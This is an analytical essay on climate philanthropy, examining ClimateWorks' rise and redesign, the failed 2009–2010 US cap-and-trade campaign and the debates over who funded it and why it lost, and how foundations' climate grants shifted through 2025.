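The case study describes an organization "designed by engineers and corporate consultants" on the assumption that governments wanted to solve climate change and needed help with the details. When political opposition grew, few governments wanted the policies on offer. The case study also faults ClimateWorks for an unclear structure, too little collaboration, poor responses to feedback, and a reductionist approach that made no allowance for changing attitudes. Several staff members thought they worked in a "Silicon Valley echo chamber". One called the consultants' framework a "straitjacket" that kept ClimateWorks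 from drawing on social movements.

The founders had expected other donors to follow them, but ClimateWorks never raised the extra $600 million a year that the plan required. It did find partners for particular projects. According to Bridgespan, a consulting firm for nonprofits, the Ford and Moore foundations joined ClimateWorks and Packard in 2010 to create an alliance on forests and land use. Ford's David Kaimowitz said that Ford saw an opportunity to work with foundations that did not share its vision. Foundations were probably more willing to join that kind of partnership than to contribute to somebody else's finished plan.

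ClimateWorks also lost one of its three founders. McKnight stopped giving after four years, upset that it had no board seat and no way to contribute its experience in building diverse networks and getting groups to collaborate. The remaining funders wanted more control, while staff complained that funders already had too much. Brest and Harvey later warned that confusion over whether a funder's or a grantee's strategy takes priority threatens results. ClimateWorks was both a funder and a grantee, and apparently had this problem with its own funders and with the groups it funded.

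Marc Gunther, in a 2018 Chronicle of Philanthropy article, quotes the case study as calling the effort both "brilliant" and "an epic failure". Peterson told Inside Philanthropy that ClimateWorks was "a billion-dollar bet that went bust", but also praised its courage in learning from the experience.

Gunther writes that the case study became public only because WikiLeaks published the hacked email of John Podesta, a Democratic political adviser on ClimateWorks' board, and that the study was still missing from ClimateWorks' website in 2018. The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote in 2022 that ClimateWorks had released it in 2016, but Podesta's email leaked that same year, so the Chronicle may have mistaken the leak for a release. Hewlett and Packard deserve credit for commissioning such a critical study, but other donors and grantees who could have learned from it were able to read it only because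 of the hack.

The testimony in the press accounts comes mainly from people inside ClimateWorks. It is good evidence of muddled management but much weaker evidence of whether grantees changed their plans to suit the grid. Local groups several steps down the chain of grants from Hewlett may never have seen the grid.

### The defense and the redesign after 2012

The best argument for ClimateWorks is that its first years had some success when measured in tons. Hewlett commissioned a separate review from the consulting firm David Gardiner & Associates, which finished it in February 2012. According to ClimateWorks, the reviewers found that its network had contributed to policies that would reduce annual emissions by about 3 billion tons in 2020 if governments fully carried them out. That is half of ClimateWorks' goal for that year and about a fifth of the 14 billion tons it thought the world needed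 to cut.

The figure needs two large qualifications, because the network's contribution may have been small and governments often enforce rules badly. ClimateWorks warned that local resistance in China was often strong. But even if the network deserved credit for only a hundredth of those cuts, that would be 30 million tons a year. At that rate, a few years of spending at this level would have avoided emissions at a modest price per ton.

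Defenders can also point to the growth in climate giving, though nobody can tell how much of it ClimateWorks deserves credit for. ClimateWorks estimates that foundations gave $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion in 2019, and calls this an eightfold increase over the $200 million a year that its original partners put in. But this compares the whole field in 2019 with three foundations in 2008. Adding the roughly $200 million that others were already giving makes the increase closer to fourfold. Much of the increase came after the redesign, with the total doubling between 2015 and 2019, and rising alarm about the climate would have brought in some of the money anyway.

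The redesign began when Charlotte Pera became chief executive in 2012. In November, about 20 people from the three founding foundations met at Hewlett to discuss what to do next. This was the first meeting of the Funders Table, a regular gathering of large climate funders. Within a couple of years, the meetings lasted a week, and by 2020 the members came from roughly 20 institutions in the United States and Europe.

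Kramer says that Hewlett thought seriously about whether to continue its support, and decided to continue because of the restructuring and because ClimateWorks helped climate philanthropy grow. Under the restructuring, foundations would mostly make their own grants, while ClimateWorks supplied research, kept a database of who was funding what, and filled gaps, especially in cross-border work. ClimateWorks' income fell from $170 million in 2012 to $54 million in 2015. Kramer calls the original ClimateWorks the "800-pound gorilla" of its field and considers its willingness to give up that role one of its greatest strengths.

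Pera describes the aim as helping funders learn together and build trust, without making sure they all share a vision. ClimateWorks Foundation's *Amplifying Climate Philanthropy* (2020) gives a gentler history, in which the field had grown by 2012 and ClimateWorks had to change to support it. ClimateWorks eventually built a formal way to hear complaints. Its *Listening to lead* (2025) describes anonymous surveys of its grantees that an outside organization conducted in 2017, 2021 and 2024.

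Edouard Morena, the politics lecturer who studies climate foundations, doubts that the change went far enough. He told Inside Philanthropy in 2020 that the funders still formed a closed network, and that groups outside their strategy could find it very hard to get money because "you have to be validated by everyone, basically." His complaint is compatible with Pera's aim, since funders who meet to learn from one another can still form the same opinion of an applicant.

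### Concentration, ranking or management

Bad management probably led McKnight to withdraw its support from ClimateWorks and made it harder to attract other donors. A better-run organization might also have listened when people warned that the politics were changing. But it would still have gone into the Copenhagen talks and the fight over the climate bill with the same beliefs about governments, and it probably would have failed at both.

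Because about half the field's money was in one organization, a wrong assumption there could affect grantees on several continents, and its internal quarrels could hold up much of the field. But the assumption predated the pooling of the money. Six foundations had sponsored *Design to Win* before ClimateWorks existed, and Hewlett, Packard, the Energy Foundation and the Sea Change Foundation all made major grants alongside ClimateWorks to national environmental organizations and policy groups. Without ClimateWorks, these funders might well have made much the same bet separately.

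The founders returned most of the grantmaking to individual foundations, but ClimateWorks kept carbon emissions as its "North Star", in the words of Surabi Menon, its vice president of global intelligence. This suggests that the founders blamed central control more than the measurement of tons. Kramer also criticized the strategy itself, telling Swift that Hewlett's approach before the climate bill failed had been "too singular" in its choice of policy and "too technical".

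ClimateWorks' regions shared the same central management, funders and grid, so comparing them helps to separate these explanations. In China, the government expanded the efficiency program from a thousand large companies to more than ten thousand, after years of technical help from ClimateWorks' partner there. In Europe, the European Commission's 2011 plans for 2050 used much of the European Climate Foundation's analysis. In the United States, the network helped win strong fuel economy standards, which the Obama administration could issue without a new law, but failed to get a climate bill through the Senate.

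This evidence comes from ClimateWorks, and some of these governments would have acted without its help. Still, the pattern fits the case study's criticism that ClimateWorks offered technical help on the assumption that governments wanted it. The approach seems to have worked where officials had already decided to act and had the power to do so, but technical help was not enough elsewhere. The Sudoku did not include a government's willingness to act, so ClimateWorks could not use it to tell which places needed technical advice and which first needed a political majority.

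## The cap-and-trade campaign of 2009–2010 and the dispute over its failure

The climate bill that ClimateWorks and its allies lost in the Senate would have created a cap-and-trade system, limiting total emissions, tightening that limit over the decades, and letting companies buy and sell permits to emit. Many environmentalists had once preferred taxes or direct regulation, but trading gained support after Congress adopted it in 1990 to reduce acid rain and power plants cut their emissions more cheaply than expected. Fred Krupp, head of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), had worked on the 1990 law with Jim Rogers, an electric company executive. Both hoped to repeat the deal for carbon dioxide.

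Foundations took up cap and trade early. Skocpol (2013) recounts in *Naming the Problem* how Hal Harvey led Hewlett's support for a bipartisan commission that recommended a national cap-and-trade system in 2004. Three years later, *Design to Win* made a cap a priority for the whole group of funders. But the idea also had strong backers outside the foundations. A bill from Senators John McCain and Joe Lieberman won 43 votes in 2003, and both presidential nominees supported some version of cap and trade in 2008. The foundations gave EDF and similar groups the means to work on the policy full time, but they probably did not persuade EDF to support it, since EDF had promoted it for years.

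The campaign worked mainly through the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which brought together the heads of more than two dozen large companies and the leaders of EDF, NRDC and a few other environmental groups. It launched publicly in January 2007, and members paid $100,000 a year. The environmental groups expected the companies to win Republican votes, which they needed because Democrats from coal and oil states would vote no. The members spent two years bargaining over how fast emissions should fall and which industries should get free permits, and published their blueprint in January 2009.

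The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favor. That summer, activists from the Tea Party, a new conservative protest movement, confronted Democrats at public meetings, and advertisements warned that the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year. In the Senate, supporters needed 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority block a bill. One compromise after another collapsed. In July 2010, with no Republican senator willing to support any version, Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up without holding a vote.

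### Who paid for the campaign

Matthew Nisbet's count of grants is the usual source on who paid. In the 2018 version, Nisbet writes that the funders allied around *Design to Win* gave out more than $368 million between 2008 and 2011, that 25 groups got more than half of it, and that very few grants paid for grassroots organizing. The original count, in *Climate Shift* (Nisbet 2011), lists 1,248 grants from nine foundations between 2008 and 2010, with just under half the money, $182 million, going to the 25 groups. The 2008–2010 dates are probably right, because Nisbet used records available in January 2011. Some foundations' records were missing, and the true total may have exceeded $560 million.

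Fourteen of the 25 groups helped lead the push for cap and trade. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a centrist think tank, received the most money, $34.6 million. Yet Nisbet could link only $39 million of the grants, about a tenth, to cap and trade. Another $32 million went to work on an international agreement or on particular countries' policies, and $18.7 million to limiting coal plants. The one-tenth share probably understates the funders' commitment to the bill, because a grant for economic analysis could also help the campaign. *With Federal Climate Action Back on the Table, How Will Funders Respond?*, a 2020 article, cites an estimate that foundations and wealthy individuals gave large environmental groups at least $100 million for the effort, and lists ClimateWorks, Hewlett and Packard among its largest supporters.

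As part of the campaign, Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection announced in 2008 that it would spend $300 million over three years on persuading the public. It spent only $115 million in the first two years, including $34 million on advertising in 2009. The announcement may have helped opponents more, because a coal industry coalition cited Gore's supposed $100 million a year when it asked its own members for money, and raised its advertising budget to $31 million.

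### Insiders without an outside

Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, asked why Congress passed President Obama's health insurance law in March 2010 while the climate bill was failing. Her answer starts in early 2008, before the presidential election, when the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies began funding Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community groups. The foundation eventually supplied $27 million of the coalition's $47 million.

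The coalition planned to work in all fifty states through organizations that already had members there. It also agreed on a set of demands, the best known of which was a public insurance plan to compete with private ones. In January 2010, Republicans won a Senate seat in Massachusetts and the health bill nearly failed. The coalition then dropped the public plan but kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest.

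Clean Energy Works, a group in the climate campaign, reportedly sent about 200 organizers to 28 states and spent $50 million on advertising, slightly more than the health coalition's entire budget. But it began only after the House had voted, and it promoted the general idea of "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security" while leaving the details to USCAP. In a Rasmussen poll just before the House vote, only 24% of Americans said they understood what cap and trade meant. The campaign had more money than the health coalition, so if Skocpol is right, the funders' mistake was to spend it late and on advertising.

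Skocpol also thinks the environmental groups had a weak bargaining position inside USCAP. A company could help write the bill there while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against it. EDF and NRDC could not hedge this way because the coalition would have fallen apart if they had disowned its compromises. They also wanted a law more than the companies did, so they kept making concessions on free permits. When the Senate talks failed, some senators had other bills, including one to tax carbon and return the money to households as dividends, but no organized coalition supported any of them.

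The health comparison is less clear-cut than this suggests. People who had worked on the health bill in Washington, especially in the Senate, dismissed the coalition's efforts when Skocpol and a colleague interviewed them. Skocpol believes the coalition helped them more than they knew. That is possible, but she infers it largely from the timing. Michael Grunwald objected in Time that the health law was itself an insider bargain, rescued because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi insisted on going ahead and Democrats feared that failing would look even worse. David Roberts, who praised Skocpol's diagnosis in the environmental magazine Grist, doubted her remedy and the importance she gave to the health coalition.

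The fullest reply came from Eric Pooley, who had followed the campaign as a journalist and then joined EDF. In Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, Pooley says USCAP was never meant to get the bill passed alone. EDF and others also sought out unions, veterans and religious groups, but none of these alliances became strong enough. He says the opportunity created by the 2008 election was too brief to build a movement, and some groups with local networks disliked the bill and stayed out of the campaign. Pooley concludes that the campaigners had the right strategy but executed it badly.

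Pooley was defending an employer, but his point about the sidelines matters. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and 350.org, a new activist group, thought the bill gave too much to polluters. The National Wildlife Federation left USCAP in early 2009. The foundations' money had not united the whole movement behind the bill, and grassroots pressure was lacking partly because activists had read the bill and did not want it. A grant for organizing would not have changed that unless the activists also got a say in the bill's contents.

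The point about time is weaker, because the health coalition got its first large grants less than a year before Obama took office, while USCAP had been meeting since 2006. Funders had the money for years of bargaining and could have paid for organizers at the same time.

### The other reports and their sponsors

Skocpol's report came out with a companion, *The Too Polite Revolution* (2013), by the journalists Petra Bartosiewicz and Marissa Miley. They interviewed most of the participants and described how major environmental groups put climate at the top of their agendas and moved staff into lobbying. They blamed the defeat on the groups' faith in polite bargaining with industry. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes their finding that "very little" of the campaign's money went to grassroots organizations. But many of the Senate staffers they interviewed said the bill was doomed from the start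 because it needed 60 votes.

Sarah Hansen, a consultant to foundations, had made a broader complaint about environmental giving in general the year before, in *Cultivating the Grassroots*, a report for the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Environmental Grant Makers Favor Large Nonprofits, Study Finds* (2012) gives the main figures. Half of the money went to national organizations with budgets of at least $5 million, which made up 2% of environmental groups. Only 15% of all grant money helped poor communities, and 11% supported grassroots advocacy and organizing. Hansen wanted at least a fifth to benefit lower-income and minority communities.

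These figures show who got the money, but not that dividing it differently would have won more. Hansen says that funders spent $10 billion between 2000 and 2009, mostly on top-down strategies, and that the movement had not won a significant policy victory since the 1980s. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the acid rain law of 1990, or with the renewable energy mandates that most states adopted later. Skocpol, who might have been an ally, complained that Hansen wanted a fixed share of funding for small social justice groups "pretty much regardless of their relevance" to any realistic climate policy.

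The three reports are not independent of one another, because all have ties to the Rockefeller Family Fund. The fund commissioned both Skocpol's report and the journalists', in consultation with the dean of Columbia's journalism school, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *The Politics of America's Fight against Global Warming* (2013). The fund's director, Lee Wasserman, read a draft of Hansen's report, and he sat on the panel that discussed Skocpol's, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013). By 2018 the fund was supporting groups that fought pipelines and a coal terminal, so it had some interest in a finding that organizing mattered.

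Skocpol did not simply promote such groups, though. She criticized left-leaning environmentalists for never asking whether they could have done more to get a basic bill through the Senate and strengthen it later. The fund deserves some credit for paying for an inquiry and publishing the results when few other funders had done so.

### The opposite complaint

Other critics thought the funders had backed too few technologies. *Climate Shift* found little money for government's role in developing new ones, and Nisbet's later paper adds that little went to nuclear power or to carbon capture, which traps and stores carbon dioxide from power plants or factories. Work on adapting to a warmer climate also got little. Nisbet points out in the Breakthrough Institute's *Pathways to Progress on Climate Change, pt 4* that *Design to Win* had assumed the world already had the technology it needed. A funder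 who believed this had little reason to pay for research or for lobbying the government to do more of it.

These critics had a political argument as well as a technical one. Many conservatives liked nuclear power, so a plan that included it might have drawn support that a cap could not. In October 2010, the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the moderately liberal Brookings Institution jointly proposed $25 billion a year in federal spending on clean energy innovation, which showed that some agreement between experts from both camps was possible.

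It is much less clear that Republicans in Congress would have voted for it. Senate negotiators had already offered concessions to oil states and still could not find a Republican supporter. The Tea Party also opposed large new spending programs. Skocpol objects that new technologies would struggle to compete with cheap fossil fuels without a carbon price, so Congress would eventually have to act anyway.

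If solar and wind power had stayed expensive, a portfolio with almost nothing in nuclear power or carbon capture would have been a serious mistake, whether or not the bill passed. Instead, solar panels became far cheaper. *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)*, another essay by Nisbet, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, attributes this partly to the kind of market-building policies that foundations had long favored, along with government research and Chinese overproduction. The funders' bet turned out better than their critics expected, but they had put little into alternatives in case it failed.

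Addressing the two complaints would also require different grants. Hansen wanted money for communities near polluting plants and pipelines, while the technology camp wanted to work with energy companies and conservatives. A funder could satisfy both by dividing its grants between them, but it would then be paying some grantees to promote carbon capture and others who might well oppose it.

### How much the opponents spent

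*Climate Shift* caused most of its trouble with a different claim, that environmentalists had nearly closed the financial gap with their opponents. The report called the campaign possibly the best-financed political cause in American history. Its 2009 figures were:

| | Environmental side | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits' and trade associations' spending on all programs | $1.4 billion | $787 million |
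| Part of this spent on climate and energy (estimate) | $394 million | $259 million |
| Climate and energy spending free of limits on lobbying | about $75 million | about $173 million |
| Lobbying on all issues, including by companies | $229 million | $272 million |

The third row is calculated from the report's percentages. American tax law limits how much an ordinary charity can lobby, and only 19% of the environmental groups' climate and energy spending came from organizations without that limit. For opponents the share was about two-thirds, because many were trade associations. The environmental groups therefore had 50% more to spend overall than their opponents, but less than half as much money that they could spend entirely on the fight over the bill.

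Romm (2011), a climate blogger at the Center for American Progress, made a similar objection much more heatedly. Romm called the report "error-riddled" and wrote that environmentalists were far behind in the spending that mattered, on lobbying, advertising and elections. The lobbying totals in the last row also overstate what the environmental side spent on the climate bill, because they include all lobbying by companies such as General Electric, whatever the subject. Nisbet warned against reading them as spending on the bill.

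Pielke (2011), who had reviewed the report before publication, replied that the fight was "two Goliaths slugging it out" rather than David against Goliath. Skocpol thought Nisbet had made mistakes and considerably overstated the environmentalists' resources, but had shown that this was probably the best-funded legislative campaign they had ever run. Mooney (2011), in *Miller-McCune on the Nisbet Climate Report*, objected less to the report's figures than to its framing, which played down conservative attacks on climate science.

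The Nathan Cummings Foundation, which funded Nisbet's *Climate Shift* with a $100,000 grant from its Ecological Innovation program, also had a point of view. The report ended by describing an "Innovation" network as a second force that deserved attention alongside the "Green" one. Skocpol read this as a plea for funders to move money toward innovation groups. But the critics mostly attacked Nisbet's comparison of the two sides, and their objections largely don't affect the count of foundation grants.

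### Whether any campaign could have won

The House vote gives a rough estimate of the bill's support in the Senate. Of the 255 House Democrats who voted, 44 voted no, and of the 176 Republicans, eight voted yes. At the end of 2009, Democrats and their independent allies held 60 Senate seats and Republicans held 40. If senators had split in the same proportions, the bill would have had about 50 Democratic votes and two Republican ones, which is a majority but eight short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Actual Senate support was probably lower, because a small coal state has as many senators as California.

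The kind of organizing that helped the health bill would not easily have closed this gap. Health reformers had to hold together a party that mostly wanted their law, and all 60 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it in December 2009. Climate campaigners would have had to convert nearly all the Democratic senators from coal and oil states or win Republican votes. Skocpol herself says everyone knew those Democrats would vote no.

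In theory, the climate bill could have passed the Senate with 51 votes through reconciliation, which allows some budget measures to pass by simple majority and which Democrats used to finish the health law. Romm, replying to Skocpol in Grist, thinks that failing to secure this option was probably the biggest mistake. Reid had considered it in March 2009, but Krupp and Rogers talked him out of it, according to Romm's reading of Pooley's book. Rogers, by then head of Duke Energy, saw the 60-vote requirement as insurance that the bill would suit his company. If this account is right, one of the foundations' main grantees helped rule out the route that needed the fewest votes to keep a business partner happy.

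Krupp and Rogers's efforts may not have affected the outcome. In Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, Skocpol answers that more than two dozen Democrats joined Republicans in April 2009 to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. Many of those Democrats did not want to face a vote that a bare majority could win. The chairman of the Senate Budget Committee also opposed using reconciliation.

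The recession made the bill harder to pass. Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013) cites research showing that internet searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment rose, and that conservative members of Congress from poor, high-carbon districts did not vote for carbon limits. Skocpol replies that the House passed its bill during the recession. That shows the recession did not rule out a law, but the bill was so far short of the votes it needed in the Senate that losing any to the recession hurt its chances.

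Pooley and Romm both put much of the blame on Obama for choosing health care first and never making a public case for the climate bill. Skocpol points out that Obama's staff rounded up the last House votes, and doubts that he could have found Republican support where Krupp could not. Neither side can test whether a different president would have changed the outcome, but on any of these accounts, the obstacles in the Senate were beyond what a few foundations could control.

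### What the funders can still answer for

If the bill would have failed anyway, foundations did not lose it by neglecting the grass roots. The Intercept (2021) sums up Skocpol's explanation as "organizing", and many advocates took it that way. Legal Planet's *The death of climate legislation revisited* (2013) gives a more careful reading. Skocpol argued that Republican support was no longer available, so climate campaigners needed a movement that could unite Democrats around a clear proposal. She did not claim that every big law needs a mass movement. She was mostly writing about the next attempt, which she thought might come in 2017, and she said Democrats would also have to weaken the filibuster.

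The campaign could have been a reasonable bet even though it failed. Brest would accept long odds for a prize as large as a national limit on emissions, and in 2008 the odds did not look long, since McCain and Obama both supported one. Skocpol says the warning signs were in the environmentalists' own scorecards, which showed very few moderate Republicans left. But Roberts writes in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* that plenty of other people also failed to foresee the Tea Party.

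The complaint that the funders had no fallback holds up better. When a bill has poor odds, funders have reason to pay for things that will still be useful if it fails, such as local networks or research on other technologies. The funders had paid for some of these, including the fight against coal plants, but they had spent very little on organizing, and the campaign left no broad coalition that could take up another bill. People who think the campaign was doomed have, if anything, more reason to criticize the funders for this than people who think it nearly won.

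The campaign may also have done some harm. Skocpol believes it provoked opponents and helped them build strength for later fights. The coal coalition's fundraising is a small example. But the Tea Party was also fighting the health law and would have grown without a climate bill.

Some funders have since accepted much of the criticism. Justin Guay, a climate program officer at the Packard Foundation, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2018 that "we were too technocratic, too top down, and, quite frankly, politically naïve." The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which is separate from the foundation that commissioned Skocpol, recalls in Philanthropy New York's *Overcoming Setbacks* that after 2010 it had to "reflect, evaluate, learn, and redesign", and began working more with mayors, governors, businesses and religious groups. Guay was speaking in hindsight, and his admission does not show that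 a shrewder funder would have won. But even Pooley, who rejected most of Skocpol's argument, agreed that environmentalists had neither foreseen the Tea Party nor found a way to counter it.

The funders agreed less about the remedy. Tom Steyer, a billionaire climate donor, had at first believed that climate change was a technical problem that both parties would solve. He said this was "a nice thing to think but turned out not to be true", and moved much of his giving into electoral politics. Jonathan Pershing, who ran Hewlett's environmental grants, still thought funders had to work with the center and the right, because no major American environmental law had ever passed without votes from both parties.

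## Climate grants after 2010: what changed and what did not

Climate funders drew different lessons from the defeat of the 2010 bill, and their later grants give some idea of which lessons they acted on. In 2016, Nisbet collected records of 2,502 US grants that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015, worth $556.7 million in total. The Energy Foundation, Hewlett, Kresge and MacArthur supplied 52% of the money. Nisbet sorted the grants by their main purpose:

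| Purpose | Amount, 2011–2015 | Largest funders |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy and efficiency | $140.3 million | Energy Foundation (about $50 million) |
| Opposing coal | $42.2 million | Bloomberg ($20 million), MacArthur ($15 million) |
| Mobilizing the public on climate | $23.3 million | MacArthur ($10 million), Hewlett ($8 million) |
| Greener cities and regional economies | $18.7 million | Kresge ($12.9 million) |
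| Local adaptation to a warmer climate | $17.3 million | Kresge ($11.4 million) |
| Justice for poor and minority communities | $16.2 million | Kresge ($9 million) |
| Carbon capture and storage | $1.3 million | Hewlett (most of it) |
| Promoting a carbon price | $0.7 million | Not given |
| Promoting nuclear power | $0 | None |

Funding for carbon pricing almost disappeared, falling from about 10% of the money in 2008–2010 to about 0.25%, or $1.4 million, including research. The funders may have listened to their critics, but they also had little choice. After the 2010 elections, Republicans in Congress could block any carbon bill, so advocates had nothing to lobby for. NRDC turned to pollution rules that the Environmental Protection Agency could issue without Congress, and MacArthur gave it $3 million for that work.

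Cities, adaptation and justice received very little before 2010 but $52 million between them afterward. Kresge alone gave 64% of this, so most of the field's apparent change of direction was one foundation's program. Hurricane Sandy also played a part, since much of the adaptation money went to East Coast areas it had damaged. Justice grants were only 3% of all the grant money. Another $25.2 million, which Nisbet counted under renewables and efficiency, paid for insulation, clean energy and similar improvements in poorer households. Including it raises the justice share to about 7%.

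The funders also began to pay for the organizing that Skocpol and others had found missing, but most of the money went to large national groups. MacArthur gave the Nature Conservancy $10 million to mobilize voters. Hewlett gave $8 million to the Partnership Project, which coordinates campaigns for the major environmental organizations. Among the 19 funders, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund was the main supporter of 350.org, and its grants to smaller groups of this kind totaled $1.3 million.

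Two of the best-known climate campaigns of the period received very little money from the biggest climate funders. Nisbet found $1.3 million in grants for persuading universities and other investors to sell their fossil fuel shares, and $155,000 for opposing oil and gas pipelines such as Keystone XL. Some money may have reached these campaigns through broader grants or from donors outside the study. Still, activists seem to have made both national causes without much help from the biggest funders.

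Renewables and efficiency still received the largest share of the money, a quarter, or a third if advertising and other publicity for renewable energy is included. No grants supported nuclear power, and $175,000 went to opposing it. Nisbet considers this neglect a serious mistake. Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?* points out that Nisbet shares many ideas with the ecomodernists, who see climate change mainly as a problem of technology. The Nathan Cummings Foundation, which helped fund the study, had also given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, the ecomodernists' main think tank. These connections are relevant when weighing Nisbet's recommendations, but they do not affect the grant count. A few smaller funders outside the study supported groups that promote nuclear power.

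### Problems with the count

The comparison with 2008–2010 is weaker than it looks because Nisbet's two counts cover different foundations. The first covered nine funders allied around *Design to Win*. The second dropped one of them, the Sea Change Foundation, because it published too little about its grants, and added eleven others. Nisbet chose eight of the eleven for their unusual focus (such as opposition to gas drilling) or influence. Adding funders like these makes the field look more hostile to fossil fuels even if no foundation has changed its priorities.

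For example, the nine original funders gave $18.7 million to limit coal plants in 2008–2010, and the 19 funders in the later count gave $42.2 million in 2011–2015. But $35 million of the later sum came from Bloomberg and MacArthur, which were not in the first count. The other 17 together gave about $7 million in five years. Kresge, by contrast, belonged to the original alliance, so its spending on cities is better evidence of a real change.

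Many records are also missing. Nisbet had only two years of grants from Bloomberg and two from ClimateWorks. Judging by a footnote, the Energy Foundation's record seems to have the same gap, although the rest of the paper treats it as complete. These gaps could change the ranking. Michael Bloomberg reportedly spent $164 million on campaigns against coal between 2011 and 2017, but Nisbet could trace only a small part of it. If Bloomberg spent half of that before 2016, spending against fossil fuels would come close to spending on renewables and efficiency. For most of the foundations, Nisbet found grants by searching for words such as "climate", "solar" and "coal". The record of a general grant to a neighborhood group that fights a power plant might not contain any of them.

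The paper's best-known finding, that 20 organizations received more than half of the money, is wrong. Inside Philanthropy repeated it, but Nisbet's own table shows that the 20 received $230.4 million, or 41% of the $556.7 million total. The twentieth received $4 million, so it would take at least 12 more groups to reach half.

The corrected figure suggests that the money spread out a little. In 2008–2010, 25 groups received just under half of the money, while in 2011–2015 the top 25 received at most 45%. However, the added foundations had their own favorite grantees, which would make the money look more spread out even if the original funders had kept all of their grantees.

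Packard ranks only tenth in Nisbet's table of funders, with $23.5 million, because the table leaves out grants to ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation to avoid double counting. Packard gave ClimateWorks $298.7 million in these years, for use around the world, and ClimateWorks supplied about half of the $155.4 million that the Energy Foundation received. Packard was probably the largest funder if the money is counted by its source. Nisbet counted it by who chose the grantees, and on that basis the field's Herfindahl index was only about 900.

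### Where the big groups get their money

Forty-one percent is still a large share for 20 groups, but it does not show that foundations controlled them. Rachel Pritzker, who runs a fund that supports energy innovation, and Ted Nordhaus, co-founder of the Breakthrough Institute, replied to Nisbet in *A Bigger Tent*, published in Inside Philanthropy. NRDC got nearly 75% of its revenue in the 2017 fiscal year from members, other individual donors and bequests, and only 16% from foundations. For EDF, the shares were 68% and 28%. Pritzker and Nordhaus conclude that the big groups and their individual supporters set most of the agenda and that foundations follow it.

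They had little reason to make excuses for the foundations, since both wanted more money for nuclear power and thought funders had been slow to question environmental orthodoxy. They also offer a plausible reason why the same groups keep getting grants. The law requires large foundations to give away tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and few environmental groups are big enough to use that much money. Some foundations made their staff estimate the emissions avoided by each grant, which favored safe projects with quick results.

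The income figures cover a group's whole budget, though, and nearly all the foundation money for NRDC and EDF came with restrictions. Suppose a group spends half its budget on climate and gets 28% of its income from foundations, all of it for climate work. Foundations would then pay for 56% of that work. Individual donors can have influence too, and the figures do not separate a member who sends $25 from a billionaire. The reply also doesn't apply to groups with few members, which Delfin and Tang found tended to rely most on foundations.

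### The funders' strategies up to 2026

The Hewlett Foundation eventually accepted much of what both sets of critics had said. Its original approach relied on technical experts and on policies that favored clean power. The foundation's *U.S. Climate Strategy 2024–2029* (2024) lists three criticisms of that approach: progress was too slow, the policies did nothing to keep the new jobs in the United States, and, partly as a result, they failed to win broad support. The new strategy includes carbon capture and advanced nuclear power, which the technology camp had wanted since 2010.

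Hewlett had also been paying groups since 2012 to build political power among people of color and in poorer communities. It credits these groups with helping to secure $60 billion for environmental justice in the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate law, but says it gave this work less money than the technical work. This fits Nisbet's data, in which newer priorities grew while the older ones stayed large.

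The new strategy came out in August 2024 and depended on federal spending that Congress had approved under President Biden. Hewlett expected some attempts to reverse that spending, but thought the companies and workers it benefited would defend it. Donald Trump won the presidency again that November. *How to Build a Climate Funding Strategy in the Age of Trump*, published in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reports that most climate grantmakers admitted they had no shared strategy for dealing with a hostile federal government. *This Moment in Climate Action*, a review of the setbacks of 2025, puts underinvestment outside the "progressive bubble" first among the climate community's failures. Pritzker and Nordhaus had made a similar complaint seven years earlier.

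Climate giving kept growing through 2024. Menon and Dooley estimate in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* that it made up about 2.1% of all philanthropy worldwide that year, the highest share on record. More than 70% of the foundation money meant for a single country or region still went to the United States and Europe. Adaptation had long been such a minor interest that ClimateWorks did not try to track its funding until 2024. In August 2025, a group of foundations set up a $50 million fund for adaptation in poorer countries (ClimateWorks 2025).

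### The 2025 analysis of ClimateWorks

In June 2025, the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy (NCRP), which had published Hansen's report, examined the nearly $700 million that ClimateWorks granted to 499 recipients between 2015 and 2023. About 1% went directly to frontline organizations, which NCRP defines as groups that are accountable to the communities climate change hurts most and are either led by those communities or mainly serve them. Including groups with some connection to such communities raised the share to 4%. Think tanks and regranting organizations got the most.

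These percentages probably understate how much money reached frontline groups. NCRP did not track money that regranting organizations passed on, and it could not classify eight entries that combined many foreign recipients. Its staff also relied on groups' websites to decide which ones counted as frontline. One percent of $700 million is $7 million, but NCRP credits ClimateWorks with a $20 million program for workers and communities affected by the move away from fossil fuels in India, South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam. Either much of that money came after 2023 or it went to organizations that NCRP did not consider frontline.

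ClimateWorks' own labels give a similar result, however. In 2023, it labeled 19 of its 728 grants and contracts, or 2.6%, as justice and equity grants, NCRP reports. Of 49 past and present board members and executives, only 4% had worked for an organization with connections to frontline communities, and none had worked for one led by those communities. NCRP wants ClimateWorks to give frontline groups at least a quarter of its money within five years and to publish the list of funders that attend the Funders Table.

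NCRP also argues that ClimateWorks and its funders increasingly support the same organizations. Its main figure is that 83% of ClimateWorks' grantmaking goes to grantees that its funders "had not previously funded since at least 2015", up from 44%. As worded, this means the opposite, that ClimateWorks increasingly supports groups its funders had not been funding.

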